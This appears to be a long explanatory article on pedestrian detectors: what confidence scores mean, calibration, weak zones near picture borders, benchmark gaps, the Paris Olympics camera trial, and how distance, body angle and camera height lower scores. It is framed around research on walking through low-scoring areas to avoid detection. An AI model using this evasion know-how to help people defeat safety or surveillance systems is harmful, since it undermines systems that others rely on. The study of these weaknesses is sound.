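# Low-confidence areas in pedestrian detection and their use to avoid being detected

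## What a pedestrian detector's confidence score means

A pedestrian detector is a program, today almost always a neural network, that takes an image and returns a list of rectangles, each drawn around something it has classed as a person. Carmakers use these detectors for emergency braking, and operators of street cameras use them to count passers-by or as a step towards identifying particular people. Each rectangle comes with a confidence score from 0 to 1. A person's score changes with their distance and body angle, the height of the camera and the light, so a fixed camera has parts of its picture where people regularly score low. Shams, Nassi and colleagues (2025), in *A Privacy Enhancing Technique to Evade Detection by Street Video Cameras*, mapped such areas in three street scenes and computed walking paths through them. Whether those paths would keep anyone off the detector's list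 depends on what the score means and how a system uses it.

### From a video frame to a list of people

A pedestrian detector passes each camera frame through the layers of a neural network, which turn the grid of pixels into coarser grids of numbers called feature maps. Each cell of a feature map describes one patch of the frame, starting with edges and textures in the early layers and moving to larger shapes in later ones.

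The detector next generates candidate boxes. *Faster R-CNN* (Ren, He and colleagues, 2015) places nine reference boxes, in three sizes and three shapes, at every cell of the feature map. A typical map has about 2,400 cells, so one picture yields more than 20,000 candidates. For each candidate, the network computes a correction to its position and size, and a score for whether it contains any object. About 300 of the best go on to a second stage, which sorts them into classes such as person or car and gives each a final score.

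A detector learns to produce these scores from a large collection of photographs in which annotators have drawn boxes around objects by hand. Training assigns a candidate the target value 1 if it closely overlaps a hand-drawn box and 0 if it has little or no overlap with any, and adjusts the network until its outputs come near those targets. A person score therefore roughly measures how much a patch of an image resembles the patches that annotators marked as people.

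Many candidate boxes around one pedestrian will score high, so most detectors need a further step, non-maximum suppression, to remove the duplicates. The program keeps the highest-scoring box, deletes every other box that overlaps it by more than a set limit, and repeats this with the highest-scoring box that remains. Overlap is the area two boxes share divided by the total area they cover. If two boxes are 40 pixels wide and 100 tall, and one is shifted sideways by 10 pixels, they share 3,000 of the 5,000 pixels they cover, an overlap of 0.6. *Revisiting the Evaluation of Deep Neural Networks for Pedestrian Detection* (Feifel, Franke and colleagues, 2022) uses a limit of 0.5, at which the program would delete the lower-scoring box. With a shift of 20 pixels, the overlap falls to a third and both boxes stay. In crowds, two people close together can produce boxes that overlap by more than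 the limit, and the program then deletes a correct one.

Finally, the system discards every box that scores below a detection threshold and reports the rest. Researchers usually evaluate detectors over the whole range of possible thresholds, but *Conformal Object Detection by Sequential Risk Control* (2025) points out that anyone who deploys a detector has to pick a single threshold, such as 0.5.

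An invented frame shows what the choice does. Four people are in view, and four boxes remain after the removal of duplicates.

| Box | Contents | Score | Threshold 0.5 | Threshold 0.3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | Woman near the camera, facing it | 0.94 | reported | reported |
| B | Man in profile | 0.62 | reported | reported |
| C | Coat hanging on a café chair | 0.45 | dropped | reported |
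| D | Man far down the street | 0.38 | dropped | reported |

The fourth person, a boy at the left edge of the frame, has no box and therefore no score, so the system misses him at every threshold. At a threshold of 0.5, it correctly reports two people and misses the other two. At 0.3, it reports three people and mistakes a coat for a fourth. The score for the man in profile could drop from 0.62 to 0.51 without changing the output at the 0.5 threshold, but at 0.49 the system would no longer report him.

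Detectors also fail to produce a usable box for some people in real tests, though rarely at close range. Feifel and colleagues trained 44 pedestrian detectors and tested them on 348 clearly visible pedestrians within about 22 metres of a car. Even at a confidence threshold of 0.01, seven of the detectors each missed one person (0.29%).

### Counting the errors

Researchers grade a detector by comparing its boxes with boxes drawn by hand. *Pedestrian Detection*, an influential comparison of sixteen detectors by Dollár, Wojek and colleagues, counts a match when the two boxes overlap by more than 50%. Each box can match only one person and each person only one box, and the highest-scoring boxes are matched first. A matched box is a true positive. An unmatched box is a false positive, even if it is a second box on someone already matched. A person with no matching box is a false negative, or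 a miss.

The true positive rate is the share of real people that the detector finds, and the miss rate is the share it misses. In the invented frame, the true positive rate is 50% at the higher threshold and 75% at the lower one. Precision is the share of reported boxes that are correct, which is two out of two at the higher threshold and three out of four at the lower one.

The false positive rate is the share of empty areas that the detector wrongly marks as containing a person. It is harder to calculate because a picture has no natural number of empty areas. Dollár and colleagues avoid the problem by counting false positives per image. Shams and colleagues instead pick one empty rectangle in each frame and check whether any of the detector's boxes touches it. A false positive rate of 0.19 on their measure therefore can't be compared with a per-image figure from another study.

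Lowering the threshold can reduce misses, but the number of false alarms will rise or, at best, stay the same. Dollár and colleagues plot this trade-off as a curve of miss rate against false positives per image. No single threshold suits every detector. Feifel and colleagues found that the highest threshold that kept misses among nearby pedestrians to a minimum varied greatly, even between training runs of the same design that differed only in their random starting values. An operator who copies a threshold from another system may get a very different miss rate.

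### Why 0.6 is not a 60% chance

A score of 0.6 means a 60% chance that a person is there only if the detector is calibrated, meaning that its scores match how often boxes with those scores are correct. *Multivariate Confidence Calibration for Object Detection* (Küppers, Kronenberger and colleagues, 2020) gives the example that of 100 detections with a score of 0.9, 90 should be correct.

Training does not ensure that a confidence score matches the probability that a box contains a pedestrian, probably in part because of the mix of training examples. Nearly all candidate boxes in a photograph contain only background, so developers discard many of them to keep them from swamping the rest. *SSD* (Liu, Anguelov and colleagues, 2015) keeps at most three background boxes for every box with an object, choosing those with the largest errors. A score fitted to that mix won't necessarily match the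 odds on a street. Later steps can shift the scores again. *A Review of Uncertainty Calibration in Pretrained Object Detectors* (2022) found that Faster R-CNN's object scores were too low before post-processing and too high after it.

The usual measure of the mismatch is the detection expected calibration error. One sorts the detections into bins by score, takes the gap between the average score and the precision in each bin, and averages the gaps, giving fuller bins more weight:

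error = Σ (nⱼ / n) × |sⱼ − pⱼ|

Here nⱼ is the number of detections in bin j, n the total number, sⱼ the average score in the bin and pⱼ its precision. If 100 boxes score around 0.6 and 75 of them are correct, the gap between score and precision in that bin is 0.15.

Kuzucu, Oksuz and colleagues, in *On Calibration of Object Detectors*, measured a calibration error of 12.8 percentage points for one widely studied detector on photographs of everyday objects. They then fitted a correction curve that changes the scores without reversing the order of any two. The curve cut the error to 1.3 points when fitted on held-out images from the same collection, but left an error of 14.2 points, slightly worse than no correction, when fitted on a different collection. A detector can therefore be well calibrated for one kind of picture and not for another. *Generalization Under Scrutiny* (2026), a survey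 of detectors under changed conditions, reports that calibration often fails when images differ from the training set, and that scores may then be too high or too low. Küppers and colleagues found that the error can also differ between parts of one picture.

A detector can locate an object accurately and still give it a score so low that the box is discarded. *Confidence Scores in Open-Vocabulary Detection Are a Biased Mixture* (Soon and Hsieh, 2026) studies detectors that search for whatever a user describes in words. It reports correct boxes around small objects with scores of 0.08, 0.11 and 0.09, all of which a threshold of 0.3 would remove. On average, scores were 0.38 below the true share of correct boxes for small objects and about 0.21 below it for large ones. These detectors compute their scores by comparing image regions with text, which most street detectors do not, so I would not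 apply these figures to a pedestrian camera.

Different detectors also score on different scales. On the same street footage, Shams and colleagues found that correctly detected people scored an average of 0.79 with Faster R-CNN and 0.35 with RTMDet, a newer design. A score of 0.5 is therefore low for Faster R-CNN but high for RTMDet. Kuzucu and colleagues object to the common practice of comparing detectors at one fixed threshold, such as 0.3 or 0.5, because it favours whichever detectors happen to suit that value.

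Even a perfectly calibrated confidence score would not show how likely a detector is to miss a pedestrian, because calibration covers only the boxes the detector outputs. A pedestrian who gets no box is left out of the calculation. *Calibrated Alarm Thresholds for Compact Fire and Smoke Detectors* (2026) makes the related point that better-calibrated scores do not by themselves guarantee a given miss rate. The absence of a box also does not mean that the ground is empty. *Towards Reliable Detection of Empty Space* (2025) notes that standard object detectors give no probability that a region is unoccupied.

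### Five detectors, and what is in use now

Most of the evidence on low-scoring areas in street scenes comes from five detectors, released between 2015 and 2022:

- Faster R-CNN (2015) works in the two stages described above, proposing regions and then classifying them.
- SSD (2015) scores a fixed set of default boxes in a single pass. Liu and colleagues ran it at 59 frames per second, against 7 for Faster R-CNN.
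- YOLOv3 (2018) is the third version of "You Only Look Once", a family of single-pass detectors built for speed.
- DiffusionDet (2022) starts from random boxes and moves them towards objects in repeated steps, a method borrowed from image generators.
- RTMDet (2022) is a later single-pass detector designed for real-time video.

In 2026 the YOLO family is still the usual choice for live video. Jocher, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Ultralytics YOLO26*, call it the most widely deployed real-time detector in industry. They work for the company that develops the recent versions, but *Artificial Intelligence as a Tool for Combating Child Labour* (2026), on a camera system that spots children at work, also describes YOLO-type detectors as the default. The main alternatives are transformer-based detectors such as RT-DETR and D-FINE, which predict a set of boxes directly. *From White Canes to Edge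 AI* (2026), a survey of navigation aids for blind people, says this approach was meant to eliminate hand-built steps such as removing duplicate boxes. YOLO26 can also skip duplicate removal. All of these systems still use boxes, scores and a threshold, so the basic question about low scores still applies, but results from YOLOv3 may not hold for a version several generations newer.

### Three meanings of "blind spot"

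In ordinary speech, a blind spot is an area that no camera covers, such as the pavement directly beneath a camera that points across the street. Even a better detector could not detect a person there, because the person is not in the picture.

The term can also refer to ground hidden by an obstacle. Obstacles often hide pedestrians from cameras at street level. In about 2.3 hours of hand-annotated video from a car in Los Angeles, Dollár and colleagues found that over 70% of pedestrians were at least partly hidden in one frame or more, and 19% in every frame. These proportions would presumably be lower for a camera mounted high above a crossing. When an obstacle hides someone completely, the detector is again limited by what the camera records. *Tracking the Unseen* (2026), a study of how to follow a target while it is hidden, notes that YOLO detectors can only locate what is visible.

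Shams and colleagues use "blind spot" to mean ground within the camera's view where the detector gives people low scores or misses them. A human guard watching the same screen might easily see a pedestrian there. In practice, these areas can overlap with obstructions. One low-scoring area in their footage of Shibuya Crossing in Tokyo lies where a pole partly hides passers-by, and a map of average scores can't be used to separate the effect of the pole from a weakness of the detector in open view. Pedestrians can reach blind spots without special clothing and without leaving the camera's view, so it is worth computing whether someone who knows where they are could cross the scene without the detector ever reporting a person.

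## Why detectors trained on curated images perform unevenly in use

Pedestrian detectors are trained on images that photographers chose to take and dataset curators chose to keep, while street cameras film whoever passes, usually from above and at all hours. This difference causes some weaknesses that lower a detector's accuracy over a whole scene and others that affect only part of the picture. Often neither kind is visible in published test results.

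### Photographs with the subject in the middle

Photographers tend to put their subject near the centre of the frame. Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Spatial Equilibrium Object Detection*, call this photographer's bias. They divided each picture in several widely used collections into an 11 by 11 grid and counted how many of the hand-drawn boxes around objects were centred in each cell. Most were centred in the middle cells, so a detector trained on these pictures gets many examples of centred objects and few of objects near the border.

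In *Zone Evaluation* (2023), the same group (Zheng, Chen and colleagues) measured how this affects detectors. They split each test picture into a central rectangle, which takes up 4% of the picture, and four rings around it, the outermost of which takes up 36%. An object belongs to the zone that contains the centre of its box. For each zone they calculated average precision, a score from 0 to 100 that averages a detector's precision as its confidence threshold falls and it finds more of the objects. Their version also averages over ten requirements for how much a predicted box must overlap the true one, from 50% to 95%, so scores in the 40s are normal.

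All ten detectors in the comparison scored highest in the central rectangle and lowest in the outermost ring. YOLOv5, a later relative of YOLOv3, scored 46.7 in the centre and 36.0 at the border. DETR, an early transformer-based detector, scored 45.7 and 29.8. The usual single score for the whole picture does not show this difference, and for every detector it was higher than the score in any of the four rings.

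Zheng and colleagues also ran one single-pass design, GFocal, on five collections of pictures:

| Collection | Outermost ring | Central rectangle |
| --- | --- | --- |
| PASCAL VOC (everyday scenes) | 34.3 | 56.1 |
| COCO (everyday scenes) | 31.1 | 43.8 |
| Face masks | 60.4 | 70.9 |
| Fruit | 60.8 | 83.8 |
| Safety helmets | 45.9 | 47.8 |

The helmet pictures look like an exception only because the zones ran from centre to border, and the detector scored evenly across those zones. When Zheng and colleagues cut the same pictures into five horizontal strips, the scores ranged from 36.6 to 52.8.

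Object size does not fully explain the performance gap between the centre and the border of photographs. Large objects appear more often in the middle, but when the researchers compared only objects of similar size, a gap of more than 10 points remained. To test the effect of position, they cut 14,976 objects out of their photographs, scaled them all to one size and arranged them in three-by-three grids on a black background. The detector did no better in the middle cell than elsewhere and, if anything, did worse.

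The difference seems to lie in how the objects look. Inside the network, objects from the centres of test photographs resembled training objects from the centre more than those from the border. They were also easier to detect wherever the researchers placed them on the black background. The researchers call the difference imperceptible to humans, but part of it may have ordinary causes. For example, objects at the edge of a photograph are more likely to be cut off by the frame. The collections have too few labels for blur or obstruction to check this. The amount of training also matters. When the researchers reduced the number of positive training examples in the central zone, the detector became better at the border than in the centre.

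Low scores from a fixed street camera are more likely to come from unusual views of people than from their position in the picture. The camera often films people in ways a photographer would usually avoid, such as from above or half behind a pole. Even in the middle of the picture, such views can resemble the poorly learned border objects. Walking from the centre to the edge should not by itself lower anyone's score much. These are inferences from general photographs, because Zheng and colleagues did not test street cameras or report confidence scores by position.

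### Zeros around the edge

A network's design can itself create weak strips. Many layers in a typical detector are convolutions, in which a small grid of weights called a filter, often 3 by 3, slides across the picture or feature map. At each stop, the network multiplies each cell under the filter by the matching weight and adds up the results. At the border, part of the filter hangs over the edge, so designers surround the picture or map with padding, a margin of extra cells that are usually zeros.

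If a 3 by 3 filter of ones moves one cell at a time over a 4 by 4 map of ones with a one-cell margin of zeros, it gives 9 at the four inner positions, where it covers only map cells. It gives 6 along the edges and 4 in the corners, where it also covers zeros in the margin. The response weakens towards the border, equally on all sides, even though the map is uniform.

Networks also need to shrink their maps, which they often do by moving the filter two cells at a time. With its margin, the example map is six cells wide. The filter first covers columns 1 to 3, then columns 3 to 5, and has no room for another step. The same happens from top to bottom, so the filter never reaches the zeros on the right or at the bottom:

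| | Left | Right |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Top | 4 | 6 |
| Bottom | 6 | 9 |

The response is now less than half as strong at the top left as at the bottom right. A map of 5 by 5 cells would avoid this imbalance, because a third step would take the filter to the far margin.

In *Mind the Pad* (2020), Alsallakh, Kokhlikyan and colleagues found this flaw in common image classifiers, which shrink their feature maps in five steps. The standard input of 224 by 224 pixels causes uneven padding at every step, while an input of 225 by 225 avoids it entirely. Training with zeros mostly at the top and left also makes the filters' learned weights lopsided. Retraining five classifiers at the larger size made the filters more symmetrical and raised accuracy by 0.3 to 0.6 percentage points.

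The damage was much greater for a detector of small objects. The researchers had noticed that a traffic-light detector found a small, clearly visible light in one video frame but missed it in the next, after the light had moved slightly up or down. They gave the detector a blank image and found a band near the top where it tended to class anything as background. A traffic light inside the band scored 0.07, but shifting the same picture up or down restored a high score. When they filled the margins with copies of the neighbouring cells instead of zeros, the detector could find lights in that band. Retraining with this change raised its average precision from 49.6 to 57, where any box with at least 50% overlap counted as correct.

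Traces of padding seem to be common in image networks. In *Padding Aware Neurons*, Garcia-Gasulla, Gimenez-Abalos and Martin-Torres (2023) examined three popular classifiers and found that about 2% of the filters responded distinctively at the image border. Developers often build other models from such classifiers.

However, padding does not explain the general weakness near the border. When Zheng and colleagues gave GFocal's final layers padding that treats all positions alike, the differences between zones shrank, but the score in the outermost ring also fell slightly, from 31.1 to 30.4. Perhaps padding mainly harms small objects in narrow bands, which would barely affect an average over a wide ring.

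When the camera is on a moving car, a traffic light soon leaves a blind band in the picture. A fixed camera would keep the band over the same stretch of pavement for as long as the software and picture size stayed the same. Distant pedestrians would be the most likely to be missed, since they are small and, from a high camera, usually appear near the top of the picture. But Alsallakh and colleagues studied traffic lights, not pedestrians. They used a version of SSD, one of the five detectors in the street-scene evidence, but its internals were probably different. The position of any band depends on the network and its input size, so a street camera can't be assumed to have the same one. An operator could look for a blind band by shifting a frame a few pixels and running the detector again. A large jump in someone's score would suggest that the network is the cause, because the scene is the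 same.

### The people a benchmark leaves out

Standard tests can miss these weaknesses because they exclude many of the hardest cases. Researchers often compare pedestrian detectors on CityPersons, a collection of street pictures taken from a car. According to Feifel and colleagues, researchers mostly report results for its "reasonable" subset, which includes only people at least 50 pixels tall with at least 65% of their body visible.

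The usual measure is the log-average miss rate. It averages the miss rate at nine settings, from one false positive in 100 images to one per image, and lower is better. Feifel and colleagues list results for ten detectors published between 2018 and 2022, though not every detector has a figure for every subset:

| Subset | Share of body visible | Miss rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Bare | 90–100% | 5.8–7.3% |
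| Partial | 65–90% | 8.0–13.4% |
| Reasonable | 65–100% | 8.7–11.0% |
| Heavy | under 65% | 32.6–53.3% |

Detectors are usually compared by their miss rate on the reasonable subset, but a low miss rate there does not guarantee a low one on heavily hidden people. The detector APD has a miss rate of 8.8% on the reasonable subset and 46.6% on heavily hidden people. Cascade R-CNN, a general-purpose detector, has a slightly higher miss rate on the reasonable subset, at 9.2%, but a much lower one on heavily hidden people, at 36.9%.

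None of the four subsets includes people less than 50 pixels tall. Feifel and colleagues calculate that someone 1.7 metres tall appears about 190 pixels tall at 22 metres from the car's camera. The same person would appear 50 pixels tall at about 84 metres. With a wider lens or a lower resolution, that distance would be much shorter.

Leaving people out of a test can affect which detectors the developers build or keep, though it does not itself make a detector miss those people. Feifel and colleagues criticise the reasonable subset for ignoring some pedestrians directly in front of the car, but when they trained their own detectors, they kept the version of each with the lowest miss rate on that subset.

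A detector with a headline miss rate of about one person in ten would probably miss a third to a half of people largely hidden by a kiosk or parked van, although newer detectors may do better. A fixed obstacle hides the same ground from a street camera all day, so the higher miss rate would persist there.

### Moving a detector to another street

Even a complete test would measure performance only on the kind of pictures it contains. *Generalizable Pedestrian Detection* (2020) found that leading pedestrian detectors did well on pictures from the collection they were trained on and poorly on others. A general-purpose detector with no pedestrian-specific adjustments did much better on new collections. The study attributes the difference partly to designs tuned to popular benchmarks, for instance in the shapes of their reference boxes.

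Recent tests still find large drops in precision when detectors are tested on a different image collection. In *Generative Texture Diversification of 3D Pedestrians for Robust Autonomous Driving Perception*, Bhowmick, Özeren and colleagues (2026) trained YOLOv7 to find pedestrians, using 6,000 images from either KITTI or BDD100K, two collections of driving images. The KITTI-trained detector had an average precision of 88.0 on other KITTI images but only 11.1 on BDD100K. The BDD100K-trained detector scored 67.3 on BDD100K and 64.1 on KITTI. These scores require an overlap of only 50%, so they are not comparable with those from the zone tests.

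Since both training sets were the same size, the difference must come from what was in them. BDD100K includes night scenes, rain and snow, which probably helped. The 64.1 may overstate how well its detector transfers, because the paper also gives a score of 49.0 on KITTI for a version trained on 8,000 BDD100K images. Bhowmick and colleagues also started every network from random weights, and detectors that start from a network already trained on varied pictures may lose less performance.

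*Towards Robust Cross-Dataset Object Detection Generalization under Domain Specificity* (Chakraborty, Mitra and colleagues, 2026) compares four image collections, two of everyday scenes and two of driving scenes. The collections look different enough that volunteers shown pairs of pictures could tell 84% of the time whether both came from the same one. The researchers trained Faster R-CNN on each collection and tested it on all four, scoring every type of object that the training and test collections had in common.

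A detector trained on COCO's everyday scenes scored 20.6 on Cityscapes, the street images that CityPersons draws on, while one trained on Cityscapes itself scored 40.2. The Cityscapes detector scored only 1.5 on COCO and 2.5 on BDD100K, even though BDD100K is also a driving dataset. Different names for the same objects explain little of this, since scores rose by less than four points when the researchers accepted labels with similar meanings.

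Detectors trained on footage from fixed cameras can also do poorly on other fixed cameras. *BMD-45* (2026) tested vehicle detectors on traffic-camera pictures. A recent transformer-based detector scored 83.8 after training on pictures from the same collection, but 33.6 after training on UA-DETRAC, an older one. UA-DETRAC has 1.21 million boxes but only about 8,200 different vehicles, because it follows the same ones from frame to frame. In *Descriptor* (2026), a comparison of infrared collections, detectors trained on one of the largest collections did poorly on the rest, which also suggests that size is not enough.

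These tests give operators of street cameras a reason not to rely on a supplier's accuracy figure from other streets. They can't show where in the picture the detector will fail. But if a new setting lowers confidence scores generally, people who were already hard to detect would be the first to fall below the threshold, and a small weak area could grow. The BDD100K detector's results on KITTI suggest that the drop is not inevitable, so an operator has to measure it on the camera in question.

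### Cameras at the Paris Olympics

France tested automated video analysis on a large scale around the 2024 Olympic and Paralympic Games, under a temporary law. Dumont and de La Gontrie (2025) count about 800 cameras in about 70 places in *Rapport d'information*, a French Senate report. The Paris police, the national railway SNCF and the Paris transport operator RATP used one company's software, and the city of Cannes used another's. When the software detected particular events, it alerted human operators, who checked the video.

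Results varied widely by task, according to the Comité d'évaluation's *Expérimentation de traitements algorithmiques d'images légalement collectées* (2025), the report of the official evaluation committee. The software was broadly satisfactory at detecting people or vehicles in forbidden areas, movement in the wrong direction and dense crowds. There were too few alerts about sudden crowd movements to judge that task. Performance was uneven for abandoned objects and firearms, and very poor for fires and people who had fallen to the ground. The operators' counts include these:

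| Task | Operator | Correct alerts | False alerts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Entry to a forbidden area | RATP, Olympics | 1,222 | 324 |
| Entry to a forbidden area | SNCF, 56 days | 660 | 233 |
| Dense crowd | RATP, Olympics | 305 | 41 |
| Wrong direction | Paris police, Paralympics | 21 | 0 |
| Abandoned object | RATP, Olympics | 42 | 151 |
| Abandoned object | SNCF, 56 days | 206 | 423 |

An alert depends on more than finding a person. To report an abandoned bag, for example, the software must also determine that nobody nearby owns it. Some failures did involve people directly, as when the software missed a bag's owner who was sitting, partly hidden by the luggage, or dressed in a colour close to that of the floor or wall. It also mistook some seated or motionless people, including homeless people, for abandoned objects. When the Paris police tried the fallen-person function, it confused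 people with any object of similar size, and the police dropped it before the Games.

The table can't show how many people the software missed, because counting them would require someone to watch all the video and compare it with the alerts, which the operators rarely did. The committee asked several times for checks on a sample, but only some operators made them, and only occasionally. At the committee's request, the police checked one site where the software had reported two patrols entering a closed area, and found that no other patrols had come that day. Detecting both patrols is encouraging, but it is little evidence of how well the software works on a busy street.

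Operators also adjusted the software to reduce the number of alerts. At the Cannes film festival, it produced 37,194 alerts, none of which required sending anyone to the scene. For later events, the city raised the alert threshold and made other changes. Staff found the results more useful, but reducing false alarms may also have caused the software to miss more of what it was meant to detect.

The Comité d'évaluation found that the software performed differently on real cameras than in the laboratory, partly because it depended on features of its training pictures, such as how large people appeared. It was clearly less effective at night, even with infrared, and reflections and shadows caused false alerts. Operators had set up their cameras in fine weather before the Olympics. Heavy rain at the start of the Games made some detections so unreliable that the operators temporarily switched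 off some cameras.

Each camera took time to set up, and operators had little time at short events. At Cannes, the longer Christmas market allowed finer adjustments than a one-day marathon. Operators had to draw the area to watch on a flat picture, in which the head and chest of someone standing safely on a platform can appear to be over the tracks. If a knock or maintenance work moved the camera, the drawn area no longer matched the ground, and the software produced many false alerts and missed events until staff set it up again.

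The committee reports fewer false alerts when cameras were closer to what they were filming, and better results in station corridors than in open spaces. Operators often mount street cameras high up to protect them from damage and theft, but the greater distance and steeper angle can make detection worse. Crowd counts were less accurate when cameras were too close for people's whole bodies to fit in the picture. Cannes got better firearm detection after choosing lower cameras, but it had also improved the software's settings, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from camera height.

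## How distance, body angle and camera height change the score

When Cannes chose lower cameras, people were closer to the lens and the viewing angle was less steep. A detector's score also depends on the direction a person faces. These effects overlap on real streets, so separating them takes a controlled experiment. Shams and colleagues ran one and found large swings in score, but they filmed only one person, and larger tests confirm only some of their findings.

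### How large a person appears

A person's height in the picture follows from similar triangles:

height in pixels = focal length in pixels × real height / distance

A lens with a narrower view has a longer focal length. If a picture is 1,920 pixels wide and the lens takes in 90° from left to right, the focal length is 960 pixels. Someone 1.7 metres tall then has these heights in pixels:

| Distance | In the camera's picture | After shrinking the picture to 640 pixels wide |
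| --- | --- | --- |
| 5 m | 326 | 109 |
| 10 m | 163 | 54 |
| 35 m | 47 | 16 |

Many detectors shrink each picture before analysing it, so the last column is closer to what the network receives. At 35 metres, the person's head is about two pixels high and the arms merge with the trunk, so little distinguishes the person from a bollard.

Distance matters mainly because it causes this loss of pixels, which a lens with a narrower field of view can offset. Narrowing the view from 90° to 45° would make everyone about 2.4 times taller in the image. A person's real height also matters. *Descriptor* estimates that a child one metre tall, standing 50 metres away, would be 16.5 pixels tall on one infrared sensor and 23.3 on another. A car travelling at 100 km/h must already detect pedestrians at that distance to brake in time.

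Shrinking a picture can make a detector miss a person. Venkat and Anjali (2026), in *Aerial Person Detection under Edge Constraints*, filmed a walker from a drone 117.5 metres up, in pictures 3,840 pixels wide. They used YOLO11n, a small, recent YOLO model they had trained on aerial pictures of people in the mountains. When they shrank the pictures to 640 pixels wide, the walker was among the detector's 16 highest-scoring points in 1.8% of 109 samples. At 1,280 pixels wide, with the same walker, camera and distance, the figure was 89.0%.

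### Body angle, camera tilt and position in the picture

Body angle is how far a person is turned relative to the camera. Shoulders are roughly 45 centimetres wide, but a trunk is about 25 centimetres deep. With the lens from the example, someone 10 metres away is about 43 pixels wide from the front and 24 from the side. In side view, the body also blocks the camera's view of one arm, and if the person stands still, one leg blocks the view of the other.

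How steeply a camera views a person depends on its height and the person's distance. From a camera 8 metres above the pavement, the view of someone 35 metres from its pole is angled down about 12° and shows almost their full height. At 8 metres from the pole the angle is 42°, and the person looks about a quarter shorter. At 2 metres it is 74°, and the picture shows mostly hair and shoulders. Detection from a high camera is therefore harder at both ends of its range, because distant people appear small and nearby people appear foreshortened.

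A person can also stand near the edge of the camera's view. An ordinary lens changes their shape only a little there, but a fisheye lens, which takes in 180° or more, bends and squashes it. *A Real-Time Bike-Pedestrian Safety System with Wide-Angle Perception and Evaluation Testbed* (Turkcan, 2026) tested YOLO11x, the largest version of the same detector, on everyday photographs with simulated fisheye distortion. The detector found 40% of the objects with its standard training and 77% after training on distorted pictures.

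As a person walks past a street camera, their distance, their body angle and the steepness of the camera's view change together. Someone approaching along a straight pavement that passes 3 metres to one side of the camera is almost front-on at 20 metres, with a body angle of about 9°. The angle is 45° when they are 3 metres short of the camera and 90° when they draw level with it. At that point they are also largest in the picture and, if the camera is high, the view of them is steepest. A low score near the camera could therefore come from any of these factors.

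### One person at 72 positions

To separate the causes, Shams and colleagues filmed a person standing still for one minute at each of 72 combinations of distance (2.5, 5 and 10 metres), body angle (eight, in steps of 45°) and camera height (0.6, 1.8 and 2.4 metres). They did this in a laboratory and at three times of day, and ran all five detectors on the footage. For each detector and each minute of video, they averaged the scores of all the boxes labelled "person".

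Faster R-CNN's average score ranged from 0.56 to 1.0 when only the distance changed, from 0.55 to 1.0 when only the body angle changed, and from 0.57 to 1.0 when only the camera height changed. These are the most extreme cases, and all three occur in the night footage:

| What changed | What stayed the same | Average scores |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Distance: 2.5, 5, 10 m | Camera at 2.4 m, body at 90° | 0.64, 0.56, 1.0 |
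| Body angle: 0°, 90° | Camera at 1.8 m, distance 5 m | 1.0, 0.55 |
| Camera height: 0.6, 1.8, 2.4 m | Distance 10 m, body at 90° | 0.99, 0.57, 1.0 |

In daylight the same detector gave almost every position 0.99 or 1.0.

Side views scored lowest. At night, Faster R-CNN averaged 0.99 for front and back views and 0.77 for side views across all distances and camera heights. YOLOv3 had a larger gap in the laboratory, with 0.89 for front and back views and 0.44 for side views. SSD also gave some side views very low scores. In the afternoon, with the camera at a height of 2.4 metres and the person 10 metres away, it gave the front view 0.95 and the two side views 0.59 and 0.30.

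Being closer to the camera did not reliably raise the score. Faster R-CNN's night scores averaged 0.84 at 2.5 metres and 0.98 at 10 metres. With YOLOv3 in the laboratory, the camera at 0.6 metres and the body at 90°, the scores were 0.0 at 2.5 metres, 0.86 at 5 metres and 0.34 at 10 metres. Averaging YOLOv3's laboratory scores over the eight body angles gives the same pattern, and also shows that the effect of camera height depends on distance:

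| Camera height | 2.5 m away | 5 m away | 10 m away |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.6 m | 0.55 | 0.96 | 0.62 |
| 1.8 m | 0.72 | 0.90 | 0.61 |
| 2.4 m | 0.77 | 0.85 | 0.45 |

Raising the camera increased the score at the shortest distance and lowered it at the other two. The scores at 2.5 metres may be low partly because someone that close can extend beyond the picture. *TDBench* (2025), which tested models that answer questions about pictures, suggests that failures on images from very low drones have a similar cause, since large objects no longer fit in view. But Shams and colleagues do not describe the lens or the framing, so this explanation is a guess.

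DiffusionDet's scores varied much less. In the case where YOLOv3 scored 0.0, 0.86 and 0.34, DiffusionDet scored 0.94, 0.89 and 0.88. Its lowest laboratory score, 0.65, was for a person seen from behind at 10 metres, so not every detector does worst on side views. At night, however, its score fell as low as 0.42 for a side view at 5 metres. RTMDet's scores also varied little in some positions. In the afternoon, with the person 2.5 metres from the lowest camera, they stayed between 0.79 and 0.88 at all eight angles.

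### How far one person's scores can be trusted

A minute of video contains well over a thousand frames, but they are nearly identical when the person stands still, so they can't show how much the score would change with another person or another coat. Shams and colleagues also report only averages, with no measure of spread.

Comparing the two side views gives a rough check on how noisy the averages are. A person's left and right profiles are nearly mirror images, and developers commonly train detectors on mirrored copies of their pictures, so the scores should be similar, but they often differ. At night, with the camera at 2.4 metres and the person 5 metres away, Faster R-CNN gave 0.56 at 90° and 1.0 at 270°. With the camera at 1.8 metres and the person 10 metres away, it gave 0.57 and 1.0. Light from one side, something in the background or an uneven posture could explain these gaps, which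 are about as large as the biggest changes from distance, body angle or camera height. Scores generally drop in side views across many positions and several detectors, so that drop is probably real, but a single cell of the tables is weak evidence.

The averages also leave out frames in which the detector found nobody. If it drew a box in only ten frames of the minute and each box scored 0.9, the position's average would still be 0.9. A score of 0.0 presumably means the detector drew no box in any frame. For SSD and YOLOv3, the published averages are either 0.0 or at least about 0.25, which suggests the software had already discarded the weakest boxes.

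The size of the effect depends heavily on the detector. Faster R-CNN's lowest average score, 0.55, is above a detection threshold of 0.5. YOLOv3's score fell below 0.5 at 16 of the 72 laboratory positions, ten of which were side views.

Finally, the positions cover only a small part of what a street camera films. Nobody stood more than 10 metres away. If the person was about 1.7 metres tall, the steepest view was about 32° downwards, from the highest camera at the shortest distance. A camera 8 metres up would film everyone within about 11 metres of its pole from a steeper angle.

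### Body angle among 195,000 pedestrians

The side-view effect was weaker in a much larger test. Khoshkdahan, Akbari and colleagues ran eight detectors on pictures taken from cars in 31 European cities (*Beyond Overall Accuracy*, 2025). The pictures contain 194,909 pedestrians more than 60 pixels tall, each with a recorded body angle. The researchers counted anyone turned between 60° and 120° to either side as a side view.

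At a threshold of 0.25, the detectors missed 22.5% of all pedestrians on average. The miss rate for people in side view was 3.0 percentage points higher than for people facing the camera and 6.3 points higher than for people with their backs to it. The detectors still missed people in side view most often when the researchers counted only people taller than 110 pixels, so small size does not explain the differences.

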